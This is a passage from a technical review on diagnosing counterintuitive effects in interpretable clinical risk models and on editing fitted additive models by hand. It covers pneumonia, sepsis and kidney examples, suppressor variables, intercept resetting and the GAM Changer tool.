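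The reviewers should therefore have a list of the fill values and the number of patients at each one. To confirm the cause, the team can add a yes-or-no feature for "not measured" and refit the model. If missing measurements caused the dip, most of the dip should move to the new feature.

### Chance

In the newborn study, the risk of acidosis rose with the length of the pregnancy, as expected, with an odds ratio of 1.17 and a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.27. Smaller random samples from the same data often gave the opposite direction:

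| Patients in the sample | Samples with the wrong direction |
|---|---|
| 50 | 37.3% |
| 100 | 33.5% |
| 250 | 25.4% |
| 500 | 18.3% |
| 1,000 | 11.0% |

A real but modest effect can thus have the wrong sign in one out of nine samples of 1,000 patients. When the outcome is rare, the number of patients is also a misleading guide to how reliable the signs are. The surgical mortality network of Lee and colleagues had 47,988 training patients but only 389 deaths, or between four and five for each of its 86 features.

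To check whether the effect's direction is due to chance, the team can count how often it changes across the bootstrap refits. A better test is whether the effect has the same direction in later patients or at another hospital.

The sepsis model of Schamoni and colleagues shows how easily people can reach an explanation before making this check. The model gave each feature one fixed weight in a score that rises with the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Four existing conditions had negative weights, as if they protected patients. Clinicians noticed that doctors commonly give aspirin for three of them: a coronary stent, a bypass graft and one-sided paralysis. Aspirin inhibits platelets, the blood cells that form clots, and a high platelet count raised the model's risk score.

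This is a sensible hypothesis, but the weights may be noise. Schamoni and colleagues had 620 patients and included conditions that as few as 20 of them had. Across ten fits of the model, the weights for the bypass and the paralysis varied by more than their average size. The stent's weight was −0.049 with a standard deviation of 0.031. The variation across fits understates the uncertainty because any two fits shared about 89% of their training patients.

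### Which patients are in the data

The neural additive model of Agarwal and colleagues gave intensive care patients with AIDS a lower risk of death than other patients. Doctors said this was probably correct. AIDS is relatively treatable compared with other reasons for intensive care admission, and a patient admitted because of AIDS was probably not admitted for something more dangerous.

This is a selection effect. Everyone in the data was ill enough for intensive care, so the model compares patients who have AIDS to other very sick people, not to the general population. The negative effect is not an error if the hospital uses the model to rank patients already in intensive care. If the hospital used it in the emergency department to decide who needs intensive care, the effect could be a sign error, because most people there are much less ill. The team could test the doctors' explanation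 by comparing patients with and without AIDS who entered intensive care for the same reason.

Selection can also depend on what a family doctor suspects. In a study of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, men's odds of a clot were 1.84 times women's, although the researchers expected clots to be less common in men. Doctors may suspect clots more readily in women and so refer more women who turn out not to have one. If women without a clot were twice as likely as men to enter the study, each of these women should count as half a patient. With that weighting, the odds ratio for men fell to 0.92.

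The new odds ratio of 0.92 follows arithmetically from halving the number of women without a clot, which doubles the women's odds and so halves the original ratio of 1.84. The calculation shows how strong the selection would need to be to explain the result. Checking whether it was that strong would require counting the patients whom doctors did not refer.

### Features the model lacks

Blood donation lowers a donor's iron stores, so frequent donors should be more likely to have low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. But in one study, donors had 8% lower odds of low haemoglobin for each additional donation over two years. People whose haemoglobin stays high can keep donating, while others drop out or have to wait. This is confounding, in which a feature takes on the effect of something related to it that the model doesn't include.

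When the researchers added the donor's most recent haemoglobin value, the odds ratio for donations became 1.00, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.02. This removed the apparent protection but did not reveal the expected harm. A model without that haemoglobin value could still predict well among similar donors, because frequent donors did have low haemoglobin less often, but it would be a poor guide to how often someone can safely donate.

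An effect can also differ between groups of patients, which statisticians call heterogeneity. A single curve then shows an average, and its direction may depend on which group is larger. The check is to fit the effect separately in each group or to add a pairwise term. Opposite effects in two groups are rare, but fever in the newborn study seems to be a case. The researchers tried several explanations for its surprising odds ratio:

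| Analysis | Odds ratio for fever | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.68 to 1.08 |
| Fever starts at 38.5°C | 1.43 | 0.99 to 2.08 |
| Caesarean delivery added to the model | 1.08 | 0.86 to 1.34 |
| Only women with an epidural | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.64 |
| Only women without an epidural | 3.16 | 2.16 to 4.64 |

A poor threshold, treatment by caesarean and a difference between groups can each explain the effect's unexpected direction. Chance can too, because the original interval includes 1. Several of these causes may have acted together, but a team that stopped at the first analysis with the expected sign would have recorded only the first explanation that fit.

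The three explanations are not equally well supported. Adding caesarean delivery moved the estimate only from slightly below 1 to slightly above it, and both intervals include 1. The two epidural groups clearly differ, but the reason is unclear. Epidural pain relief can itself cause a fever, which might explain why fever is less alarming in these women, but not why it is associated with half the odds of acidosis. Teams should list the checks they intend to make before running any of them, and test the favoured explanation on new patients.

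### When the surprising sign is correct

In the cases so far, the surprising effect matched an association between the feature and the outcome in the data. A suppressor is a feature that gets a weight because it cancels noise in another feature, and it may have no association with the outcome itself.

Take a model with two features. Feature 1 is the signal S that the model should predict, plus some noise N. Feature 2 is the noise alone. S and N are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The best weights are +1 and −1:

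(+1) · (S + N) + (−1) · N = S

The model recovers the signal exactly. Feature 2 has no correlation with the signal, yet its weight is as large as that of feature 1. Suppose a reviewer expected a positive effect and wants to correct the minus sign:

| Change to feature 2 | Model output | Variance of output | Correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | S | 1 | 1.00 |
| Delete it | S + N | 2 | 0.71 |
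| Reverse its sign | S + 2N | 5 | 0.45 |

The correlation here is 1 divided by the square root of the variance. Deleting feature 2 leaves all the noise in place, and reversing its sign doubles the noise. Refitting after the deletion wouldn't help, because changing the weight of the one remaining feature scales the signal and the noise by the same factor.

The sign of a suppressor's weight depends only on how the noise enters the two features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* gives a more general version, in which feature 1 contains d1 times the noise and feature 2 contains d2 times. The noise cancels only if the weight of feature 2 is −d1/d2 times the weight of feature 1. If the noise raises one feature and lowers the other, the suppressor's weight will be positive.

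*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal blood pressure is 120 at age 40 and 140 at age 80. A reading of 140 is then 20 points too high for the younger patient and normal for the older one. To measure the excess, the model has to subtract half a point for every year of age, so age gets a negative weight. If a clinician removed this effect because it looked wrong, the model would overestimate the risk for healthy 80-year-olds.

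Haufe and colleagues point out that additive models have this problem as well as linear ones, and that nobody can interpret a model's effects reliably without knowing how its features relate to one another. This limits the case for readable models. A risk curve shows exactly how the model uses a feature, but clinicians' expectations are usually about how the feature relates to the disease, so a conflict between the two need not be an error.

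### Checking for a suppressor

The simplest check is to look at how the feature relates to the outcome on its own. In the worked case, feature 2 on its own has no relation to the outcome. Asthma in the invented hospital looks protective even without the rest of the model, so it is not a suppressor of this kind.

A second check is to compare each feature with the whole model's output. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, calculates the covariance between each feature and the predictions. In the worked case, the output is S, so the covariance is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. If someone tries to correct the model by reversing the sign of feature 2's coefficient, the output becomes S + 2N, feature 2's covariance rises to 2, and patients with more noise get higher predictions.

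Accuracy falls when a team deletes a suppressor and also when it deletes a feature that really predicts the outcome, so deleting the feature and checking accuracy cannot tell the two apart.

Many real cases are less tidy because the feature has some relation to the outcome too. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* uses the term negative suppression for a feature whose weight has the opposite sign to its own correlation with the outcome. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the formula for the weight of feature 2 in a linear regression with two standardised features:

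weight 2 = (r2 − r12 · r1) / (1 − r12²)

Here r1 and r2 are the features' correlations with the outcome, and r12 is their correlation with each other. Suppose two kidney markers have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with the outcome and 0.8 with each other. The first marker's weight is +0.72, and the second's is (0.3 − 0.4)/0.36, or −0.28, even though both markers rise with the outcome. The second weight reflects differences among patients with the same value of the first marker, and those whose second marker is high may be unusual in other ways.

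### Overlapping measurements in surgery and sepsis

The surgical network of Lee and colleagues may contain a case of this kind. Its predicted risk rose as a patient's minimum diastolic blood pressure fell, but also as the average diastolic pressure rose. Diastolic pressure is the lower of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. For one 81-year-old who died, a minimum of 22 added 0.27 to the log-odds and an average of 68 added 0.23.

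Lee and colleagues conclude that different summaries of a vital sign are not interchangeable. Simple algebra suggests a more specific reading. If the average has a weight of +a and the minimum a weight of −b, then

a · average − b · minimum = (a − b) · average + b · (average − minimum)

The second term is how far the pressure fell below its average. Together, the two effects may therefore measure how unstable the pressure was, which would make medical sense. This is only a hypothesis, because the curves are not straight lines. A team could test it by replacing the minimum with the size of the fall and refitting the model. If a higher average still raised the predicted risk, that effect would need its own explanation.

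The network also predicted a lower risk after longer anaesthesia. Lee and colleagues suggest that very long operations were rare and that the patients who died may not have spent much more time under anaesthesia than the others. Surgeons may also cut short an operation on a dying patient, or attempt the longest operations only on patients fit enough to survive them. Comparing durations within the same type of operation and the same urgency would help to separate these explanations. The model already included 33 groups of procedures, but a group can contain both minor and major operations.

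Two weights in the sepsis model seem to contradict Sepsis-3, the current international definition of sepsis, under which a low platelet count and high creatinine are signs of organ failure. The model learned a weight of +0.47 for platelets and −0.18 for creatinine, with each feature measured in standard deviations. Schamoni and colleagues suggest that a high platelet count before sepsis begins may worsen inflammation, and that failing kidneys may leave toxins in the blood that stop platelets from working properly.

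Overlap with other features is a simpler explanation for creatinine's negative weight (−0.18). The model also includes blood urea nitrogen (+0.22) and the ratio of urea to creatinine (+0.27). Kidney failure usually raises both urea and creatinine. If both rise by one standard deviation and their ratio stays the same, the score rises by only 0.04 (0.22 − 0.18). This kind of kidney failure therefore has almost no effect on the score, which may be a fault, but it does not appear protective. Reviewers should judge such features by changing them together, in combinations that occur in real patients.

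The platelet weight may reflect time spent in intensive care. Half of the training comparisons paired two moments in the same patient's stay, and the later moment was always the one closer to sepsis. Anything that tends to rise during a stay would look like a warning of sepsis, and platelet counts often rise in the second week after surgery. The other comparisons were between patients and may have the same problem, because patients without sepsis had a median stay of two days, while sepsis began after 7.4 days on average. Comparing patients on the same day of their stay would test this explanation.

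The Sepsis-3 definition may also be the wrong standard for judging these weights. It describes patients who already have organ failure, whereas the model learned from the 24 hours before diagnosis. The treating physicians made the diagnoses, which agreed only weakly with labels that a program derived from Sepsis-3 (0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Different curves from equally accurate models

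Even with identical data, the shape of a curve depends on the algorithm that fitted it. Chang and colleagues compared several algorithms on ten data sets, including the 14,199 pneumonia patients and the intensive care patients in MIMIC-II:

| Algorithm | Typical curve | AUC, MIMIC-II | AUC, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Many small steps | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| XGBoost limited to one feature per tree | Many small steps | 0.835 | 0.850 |
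| Fused lasso (FLAM) | Flat stretches with a few jumps | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Splines | Smooth | 0.828 | 0.852 |
| Logistic regression | Straight line | 0.793 | 0.837 |

The first four differ by less than a point of AUC, but one can show an effect for a feature where another shows none. The fused lasso penalises every difference between neighbouring values, so it flattens small effects. A spline can't drop suddenly, so it could not reproduce the dip at a P/F ratio of 332. Instead, the filled-in values distorted its curve between 300 and 600, and it underestimated patients' risk throughout that range. A smooth curve can therefore hide a data problem that would show up as a sudden dip in a jagged one.

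Jagged curves have the opposite fault and can show drops and jumps that aren't real. Chang and colleagues kept the real MIMIC-II patients but simulated their outcomes, so they knew the true curves. When the true curve for systolic blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. With the real outcomes, the boosting machine had shown dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors starting treatment at those values.

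The simulation makes that explanation less certain, since two of the three irregularities can appear when the true curve has none. The neural additive model of Agarwal and colleagues also has jumps at all three values, which somewhat supports a real effect. But it was trained on the same patients, and its hidden units were designed to produce jumps. Data from another hospital, or records of who received treatment, would be stronger evidence.

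The algorithm also affects how an effect is divided among correlated features. Chang and colleagues built a variant of the explainable boosting machine that chose the most useful feature at each step instead of cycling through the features. Its average AUC was only 0.4 points lower than the ordinary version's, but on data about criminal defendants it showed almost no effect of race where the ordinary version showed a clear one. Other features had probably absorbed the effect. An asthma effect in a pneumonia model could similarly move into the curve for chronic lung disease, so a flat asthma curve doesn't prove that the problem is absent.

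Agarwal and colleagues switch off some features' networks at random during training, which makes the model more likely to share effects across features. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models overall because they spread effects across features and show abrupt changes. In the simulations, though, the fused lasso came closest to the true curves on average in the worst case, slightly ahead of XGBoost and well ahead of the boosting machine.

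A team with a disputed curve can refit it with a tree-based model and a spline. If the direction changes, it is too early to explain the effect medically. If it stays the same, the pattern is probably in the data, but this check can't rule out treatment, selection or suppression as the cause.

### From symptom to check

The table lists the quickest checks first. A curve may match several rows, so a team should run every check that applies before settling on a cause.

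| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is the mirror image of the expected one | Reversed code | Read the data dictionary and compare entries with patients' charts |
| Risk falls at extreme values that come mostly from one hospital | Mixed units | Plot the values separately for each hospital |
| A sudden dip or peak at a single value | Filled-in measurements | Count the patients at the fill value, then refit with a "not measured" feature |
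| The direction changes between resamples | Chance | Test the direction in later patients or at another hospital |
| The direction changes with the cut-off | Badly drawn category | Fit a curve to the original measurement |
| The direction or shape changes with the algorithm | Habits of the algorithm, or correlated features | Refit with trees and with splines, and compare the curves of related features |
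| The feature has no relation to the outcome alone but a large weight in the model | Suppressor | Calculate its covariance with the model's output |
| Two measurements of the same thing have opposite effects | Overlapping features | Change them together, or replace one with the difference between them |
| The effect has opposite directions in two groups | Heterogeneity | Fit each group separately or add a pairwise term |
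| Everyone in the data passed through the same referral or admission decision | Selection | Compare patients who entered for the same reason, and count those left out |
| The effect disappears when the model includes another feature | Confounding | Repeat the analysis with that feature in new patients |
| Doctors act early on the feature and have an effective treatment | Treatment paradox | Compare treatment rates, then hospitals or periods with different practices |

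## Correcting a fitted model by hand: reversing, removing or reshaping an effect

Once a team has identified a likely cause for a disputed effect, it can correct the fitted model without retraining it, by reversing the effect, removing it or reshaping part of its curve. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the right edit is harder because the hospital's own data often can't show what the correct effect is.

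### What an edit does to one patient

Reversing and removing an effect both multiply a feature's contribution by some number k. If c is the old contribution, then

new contribution = k · c

change in log-odds = (k − 1) · c

Removing the effect means k = 0, and reversing it means k = −1. A reversal therefore moves the patient's log-odds by −2c, twice as far as a removal. For the invented pneumonia patient, whose asthma contribution was −0.6, the results are:

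| Edit | Asthma contribution | Total log-odds | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | −2.8 | 5.7% |
| Halve the effect | −0.3 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Remove it | 0 | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| Reverse it | +0.6 | −1.6 | 16.8% |

Reversing the effect multiplies this patient's predicted odds of death by e^1.2, or about 3.3. If the hospital sent every patient with a predicted risk above 15% to intensive care, the choice between removing and reversing the effect would determine whether this patient went there.

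In a neural additive model, a developer can reverse an effect by changing the sign of one output weight. The contribution w·h(x) becomes −w·h(x) at every value of x, which flips the whole curve about zero. Risk scores change most for patients whose original contribution was furthest from zero. The developer should plot w·h(x) before changing the sign, because a curve can be correct even when its output weight is negative.

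### Why the intercept needs resetting

An edit to the asthma effect can also change the risk of patients who don't have asthma. If one patient in ten has it, as in the earlier example, centring gives its absence a contribution of +0.067. Take 1,000 patients who differ only in asthma and whose other contributions, with the intercept, add up to −2.2:

| Edit | Risk with asthma | Risk without asthma | Predicted deaths per 1,000 |
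|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 10.6% | 101 |
| Remove both values | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100 |
| Reverse both values | 16.8% | 9.4% | 101 |
| Reverse only the "yes" value | 16.8% | 10.6% | 112 |

Editing both values keeps the average log-odds the same, so the number of predicted deaths barely changes. Reversing only the "yes" value adds 11 predicted deaths. The team would have to lower the intercept by about 0.12 to bring the total back to 101, and the risk for patients with asthma would then be 15.2%. If the team set only the "yes" value to zero, patients with asthma would still score 0.067 below everyone else, so a small part of the protective effect would remain.

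The error can be much larger if the curve isn't centred. If a feature's contributions average −0.5, reversing the output weight makes them average +0.5. This raises log-odds by 1 on average, enough to move a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 23% without any medical reason. Centring the curve before reversing it avoids this.

To reset the intercept, the software adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds, chosen so that the average predicted risk equals the target rate. In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024) take a shortcut with a neural additive model that reads hospital notes, fixing the intercept at the log-odds of the disease's frequency. If the disease were rarer in another population, say 5% instead of 10%, they would change only the intercept, from −2.2 to −2.9, and assume that the contributions still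 hold.

The shortcut isn't exact for an explainable boosting machine. In an engineering study of earthquake damage (*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*), Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) explain that centring makes the intercept equal to the model's average output in log-odds. Because the sigmoid is curved, this average generally differs from the log-odds of the observed rate.

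The target rate depends on the purpose of the edit. After correcting a coding error, the team should match the observed death rate. A model meant to estimate risk without intensive care should not match it, because the observed rate reflects the lives that intensive care saved. At the invented hospital from the discussion of treatment, if one patient in ten had asthma, about 98 in 1,000 patients would die under current care and 128 without intensive care. Fitting the intercept to the lower rate would make the edited model underestimate risk for almost everyone.

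### When reversing a sign is the right repair

Reversal is exactly right when an effect is a straight line, or a yes-or-no feature, and the feature arrives coded backwards at the point of use. Suppose a developer trained a model with x = 1 for kidney disease and obtained a coefficient of +0.8, but the hospital's live system sends z = 1 for patients without kidney disease. Since x = 1 − z, the correct contribution is

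0.8 · x = 0.8 · (1 − z) = 0.8 − 0.8 · z

The coefficient becomes −0.8 and the intercept rises by 0.8. If a developer changed the sign but forgot the intercept, every patient's log-odds would be 0.8 too low, and a risk of 10% would appear as 4.8%.

Correcting the data feed is usually better than changing the model. The developer should also check how the training data were coded. If the training and live data share the same reversed coding, the predictions are already right and only the plot label is wrong, so reversing the coefficient would make the predictions wrong.

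A curved effect needs a different repair. If the live system reverses a scale, the developer has to mirror the curve left to right, so that each patient gets the contribution that belongs to their true value. Turning the curve upside down gives the same result for a straight line, apart from a constant, but not for a curve. Take an invented curve for a kidney score on which 0 is normal and 4 is severe failure, with contributions of −0.3, −0.2, 0, +0.4 and +1.2. The live system sends the scores in the opposite order:

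| Live code | Patient's kidneys | Curve mirrored left to right (correct) | Curve turned upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Severe failure | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| 1 | Serious damage | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 2 | Moderate damage | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Mild damage | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | Normal | −0.3 | −1.2 |

Both versions give sicker patients a higher risk, so checking only the direction would not catch the error. But for a patient with severe kidney failure whose score is otherwise −2.2, the upside-down curve gives a risk of 13.0% when it should be 26.9%.

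Turning a U-shaped risk curve upside down makes no sense, because normal values would then carry the highest risk. In a model of childhood sepsis described below, the temperature curve runs from −0.2 near normal temperatures to +1.5 at its highest point. Reversing the curve would change that +1.5 to −1.5, a drop of 3.0, which divides the child's predicted odds by about 20.

Reversal doesn't suit the other causes of a surprising effect either. A dip at the value used to fill in missing data affects only one point on the curve. An effect that arose by chance has no reliable size to reverse. Reversing the effect of a suppressor adds to the noise it was cancelling.

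### Why a treatment paradox does not justify reversal

Doctors regard asthma as dangerous in pneumonia. This makes asthma the most tempting case for reversing a sign, but it gives no particular reason to think that +0.6 is the right replacement for −0.6. In course slides on the pneumonia study, Verma and Gill (2021) list two possible repairs: deleting the term, or using expertise to redraw the graph so that the condition gets a positive score. The second repair requires choosing how large that score should be.

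The invented hospital shows why. There, asthma would raise the log-odds of death by 0.61 if nobody received intensive care. The learned effect depends on how many of the asthmatic patients receive it:

| Patients with the condition who get intensive care | Learned effect | Reversed effect | Effect without intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, 100% | −0.77 | +0.77 | +0.61 |
| Asthma, 90% | −0.49 | +0.49 | +0.61 |
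| Asthma, 70% | −0.08 | +0.08 | +0.61 |
| A harmless condition, 90% | −1.03 | +1.03 | 0 |

The reversed effect mostly measures how differently the hospital treats these patients. If the hospital protects people with asthma better, the reversed model predicts a higher risk for them. In the last row, doctors send patients with a harmless condition to intensive care as a precaution. Reversing the learned effect would nearly triple these patients' predicted odds of death, although the condition doesn't affect their risk. The data therefore support neither the size nor the sign of a reversed effect.

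The new value has to come from outside the model's training data, for example from a study of patients who all received similar care. Such studies usually report odds ratios, and the natural logarithm of the odds ratio is the contribution to enter in the model. An odds ratio of 1.5 becomes +0.41, which would put the invented pneumonia patient's risk at 14.3%. The borrowed contribution is only approximately right for the model, because the size of an effect depends on which other features a model includes.

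An expert can also supply the value directly. *Regression with n→1 by Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2016) uses an expert's estimate in place of a weight fitted on other patients to predict how one patient will respond to a drug. This works if the expert is accurate, as the method's simplest version assumes. A team should ask clinicians for risks rather than log-odds ("if 10 in 100 patients like this die without asthma, how many would die with it?") and then convert the answers.

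Good outside evidence may not exist. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) notes that collecting the correct data for asthma would not be ethical. Doing so would presumably mean withholding care from some patients. Removing the effect is then a reasonable fallback, although it still assumes that asthma makes no difference to risk. In the invented hospital, removal would leave the asthma effect 0.61 too low, compared with 1.10 too low for the learned effect.

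Published practice is consistent with this caution, as there appears to be no clinical case in which a team reversed a learned effect by hand and then tested or used the model, although teams may have done so without reporting it. Hegselmann and colleagues removed whole curves from their model of readmission to intensive care. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026), the bladder cancer study, corrected a reversed effect by refitting the model with constraints. McInerney and colleagues showed clinicians how much each piece of evidence from a patient's notes contributed to the prediction and asked whether this matched their intuition. The clinicians mainly judged the direction of each contribution because the sizes looked inflated, and nobody changed the model in response.

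### Reshaping part of a curve

Many faults affect only a stretch of a curve, and there a local edit is better than removing the whole effect. The best-documented tool for such edits is GAM Changer, which Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, developed with two physicians. It runs in a web browser and works with explainable boosting machines, whose curves are tables of values for narrow ranges of a feature, called bins. The user selects some bins and picks a tool:

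| Tool | What it does to the selected bins |
|---|---|
| Move | Drags them up or down |
| Interpolate | Joins the first and last bin with a straight line |
| Align | Gives them all the value of the left-hand bin, the right-hand bin or the average |
| Make monotone | Makes the curve only rise, or only fall, with the smallest possible change |
| Delete | Sets them to zero |

In logistic regression, a developer can't edit a feature's effect at only some values, because a single coefficient applies to all of them. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which edits boosting machines that detect storm clouds in satellite images, counts the ability to make such edits as an advantage over simpler models. A neural additive model has no table of bins, but a developer can calculate each curve at many values, store the results as a table and edit that.

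The monotone tool uses isotonic regression. If f1, f2, … are the old values and n1, n2, … the numbers of patients in the bins, it finds new values g1 ≤ g2 ≤ … that minimise

n1 · (g1 − f1)² + n2 · (g2 − f2)² + …

In practice, wherever a value falls below the one before it, the software replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of patients, and repeats this until no falls remain. An invented example compares it with a simpler rule that never lets a value drop below the highest one so far:

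| Bin | Patients | Old value | Isotonic regression | Highest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 50 | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 150 | +0.30 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 80 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Isotonic regression keeps the average contribution the same, so the intercept needs little or no adjustment, but it raises the risk in bin 3 partly by lowering it in bin 2. The other rule doesn't lower anyone's risk, but it raises the average contribution, so the intercept has to be reset.

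While the user edits, GAM Changer recalculates accuracy, AUC and the counts of correct and incorrect predictions, either for all the loaded patients or only for those in the selected bins or in one group, such as women. For each of the other features, it also compares the distribution among the patients affected by the edit with that in the training data, and lists the features with the largest differences first. The user can undo any edit, and the tool keeps a history with a comment for each change.

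### Editing the sepsis model

One of the physicians had trained an additive model to predict which children in a large hospital should receive treatment for sepsis. It used the records of 26,564 children and had an AUC of 0.865. Seven features were measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 recorded whether a word such as "fever" or "fall" appeared in the reason for the visit. The physician edited the model during a video call with three researchers and made these changes:

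| Feature | What looked wrong | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A peak in risk near 96°F, higher than at 95°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Temperature | A small dip at 103–104°F in an otherwise flat stretch | Flattened |
| Temperature | Many small dips at 104–105.5°F | Made to rise only |
| Respiratory rate | Risk falls when breathing is more than 21 breaths a minute below normal for the child's age | Flattened below −21 |
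| Respiratory rate | Risk goes up and down when breathing is faster than normal | Made to rise only, from +7 to +40 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls when pressure is more than 15 mmHg below normal for the child's age | Set to the value at −15 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk goes up and down at 60–80 mmHg above normal | Straight line |

The dip at 103–104°F may be another effect of treatment. The model predicted whether the hospital treated the child for sepsis, not whether the child had it. Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors may first wait to see whether a fever responds to medicine, so any treatment for sepsis starts too late to be counted in the outcome. A child with a fever in this range would then look less ill than a child with a slightly lower one.

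The physician was most worried about dips like these, and said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." This is convincing where the edit raises a dip. The edit at 104–105.5°F is less clearly safe, although the physician called it conservative. It used isotonic regression, which lowers small peaks as well as filling dips, so some children with very high temperatures will have received a lower score than before.

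The respiratory curve shows why it helps to choose the smallest edit that fixes the problem. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations too, but also a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, often breathe at these rates and usually don't need treatment for sepsis. The physician kept the plateau because it probably carried real information. The team also accepted that risk was lowest at about 5 breaths below "normal". Healthy adults tend to breathe at the lower end of the official normal range, so the curve seemed more realistic than the official definition.

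The blood pressure edit depended on which mistake the physician wanted to avoid. Of the 5,000 children whose records were loaded into the tool, only 19 had a pressure more than 20 below normal, and most of those readings were probably errors. Setting the contribution to +0.38 for everyone below −15 may therefore cause false alarms, but the physician preferred these to missed cases of sepsis. For the same reason, the team kept a sudden rise in risk above +95, although those readings were probably errors too. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a prostate cancer screening model differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

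Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there. The edits show that a physician can bring a model into line with clinical judgement in one sitting, but without results from the hospital, it is unclear whether the edited model detects sepsis better.

### Editing the pneumonia model

The second case used the records of the 14,199 pneumonia patients. The additive model had an AUC of 0.853, and a researcher edited it after discussing the changes with a physician and two colleagues. The age curve rose from about −0.4 for patients in their twenties to +0.5 for those in their nineties, then dropped after 100 to the level of patients 30 years younger. People who live that long may be unusually resilient, or the drop may come from a few unusual cases. The physicians did not want to deny care to very old patients on such weak evidence, so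 the team gave everyone over 100 the same risk contribution as patients slightly under 100.

This edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, which is two more wrong predictions among the 5,000 patients in the tool. Both were for survivors whom the model now predicted would die. The edit affected only 28 patients, so accuracy could not have fallen by more than 0.0056 even if all their predictions had become wrong. The small loss is therefore weak evidence that the edit was right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that measures taken over all patients are insensitive to such changes, and recommend looking at the affected group. Women were overrepresented in this group because they live longer.

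The predicted risk of death also jumped by 4.89 percentage points between the ages of 86 and 87. The team replaced this part of the curve with a straight line from 81 to 87, which raised the predicted risk for patients just under 87.

Removing the effect of asthma was the simplest edit. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the tool, reports a contribution of −0.2 for asthma, which the delete tool raises to 0. The original value agrees with the 20% cut in the odds that Lengerich and colleagues found.

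The team removed the asthma effect rather than reversing it. Wang and colleagues call this conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk, and they want further experiments before adjusting the effect again. They are right to wait, because nobody in the project had the evidence needed to justify a positive value.

The published edits cover only age and asthma, so a hospital would still need to decide how to handle the effects of chest pain and chronic lung disease before using the model to send patients home. It should also keep the unedited model for forecasting, since Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls that version correct for actuarial use.

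### Editing the pairwise terms as well

Deleting the asthma value does not change any pairwise term that includes asthma. Both of the edited models could contain up to ten such terms, and one for age and asthma, for example, could still lower the predicted risk for older asthmatic patients. The team therefore has to inspect every term that includes the feature.

Hsiao and colleagues offer a systematic method for this, in two stages. Their model predicts whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, and it had learned that very shallow groundwater makes sliding less likely, which contradicts the physics. In the first stage, they mark the parts of the curve they trust and fit a smooth S-shaped curve to those parts alone:

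f(x) = c / (1 + e^(−a·(x − b))) + d

The S-shape can only rise or only fall, and it levels off at both ends, so extreme values don't receive extreme contributions. In the second stage, they add the corrected curves of two features to make a new heat map and rescale it to the range of the old one. They replace cells in the old map only where the two maps differ by more than 40% of that range. For the heat map of groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the cells.

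The method could be used for clinical models, but with two reservations. First, although the corrected curves matched the engineers' expectations, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80, a much larger drop than in the clinical examples. Second, neither stage resets the intercept, so the correction can shift the average score. A higher average score may partly explain why false alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of the test sites while missed cases hardly changed.

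### When editors disagree

Wang and colleagues also tried GAM Changer with seven data scientists, four from finance, two from healthcare and one from media. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through the website of the software most people use for these models, and all had built additive models before. Their accounts of their own work are more informative. All seven had seen effects that made no sense, and most already corrected them in some way. One removed features after talking to experts, one smoothed curves with an automatic procedure, and another trained many models and kept one whose curves looked right.

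The participants then edited a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. Predicted repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, and fell once debts passed 8%. Five of the seven participants thought the low scores for people with almost no debt, which look like a mistake, made sense because such people may have little experience of borrowing.

These five still disagreed about what to do. Two raised the scores for people with little debt. One argued that other features already covered experience with credit, and the other didn't want to penalize people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern and only smoothed out the bumps. A fourth was uncomfortable with raising the scores and would have asked finance experts first. Although they agreed on the cause of the effect, their choices also depended on what each person thought should raise a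 score.

Clinicians could disagree in the same way about asthma. One might remove the effect because it reflects treatment, while another might want a positive value because a missed case is worse than an unnecessary admission. The second reason is an argument for a lower admission threshold. If the team builds it into the asthma effect, the prediction is no longer purely an estimate of risk, and anyone who later lowers the threshold for the same reason will count the harm of missed cases twice. The sepsis edits, which favoured false alarms, have the same problem.

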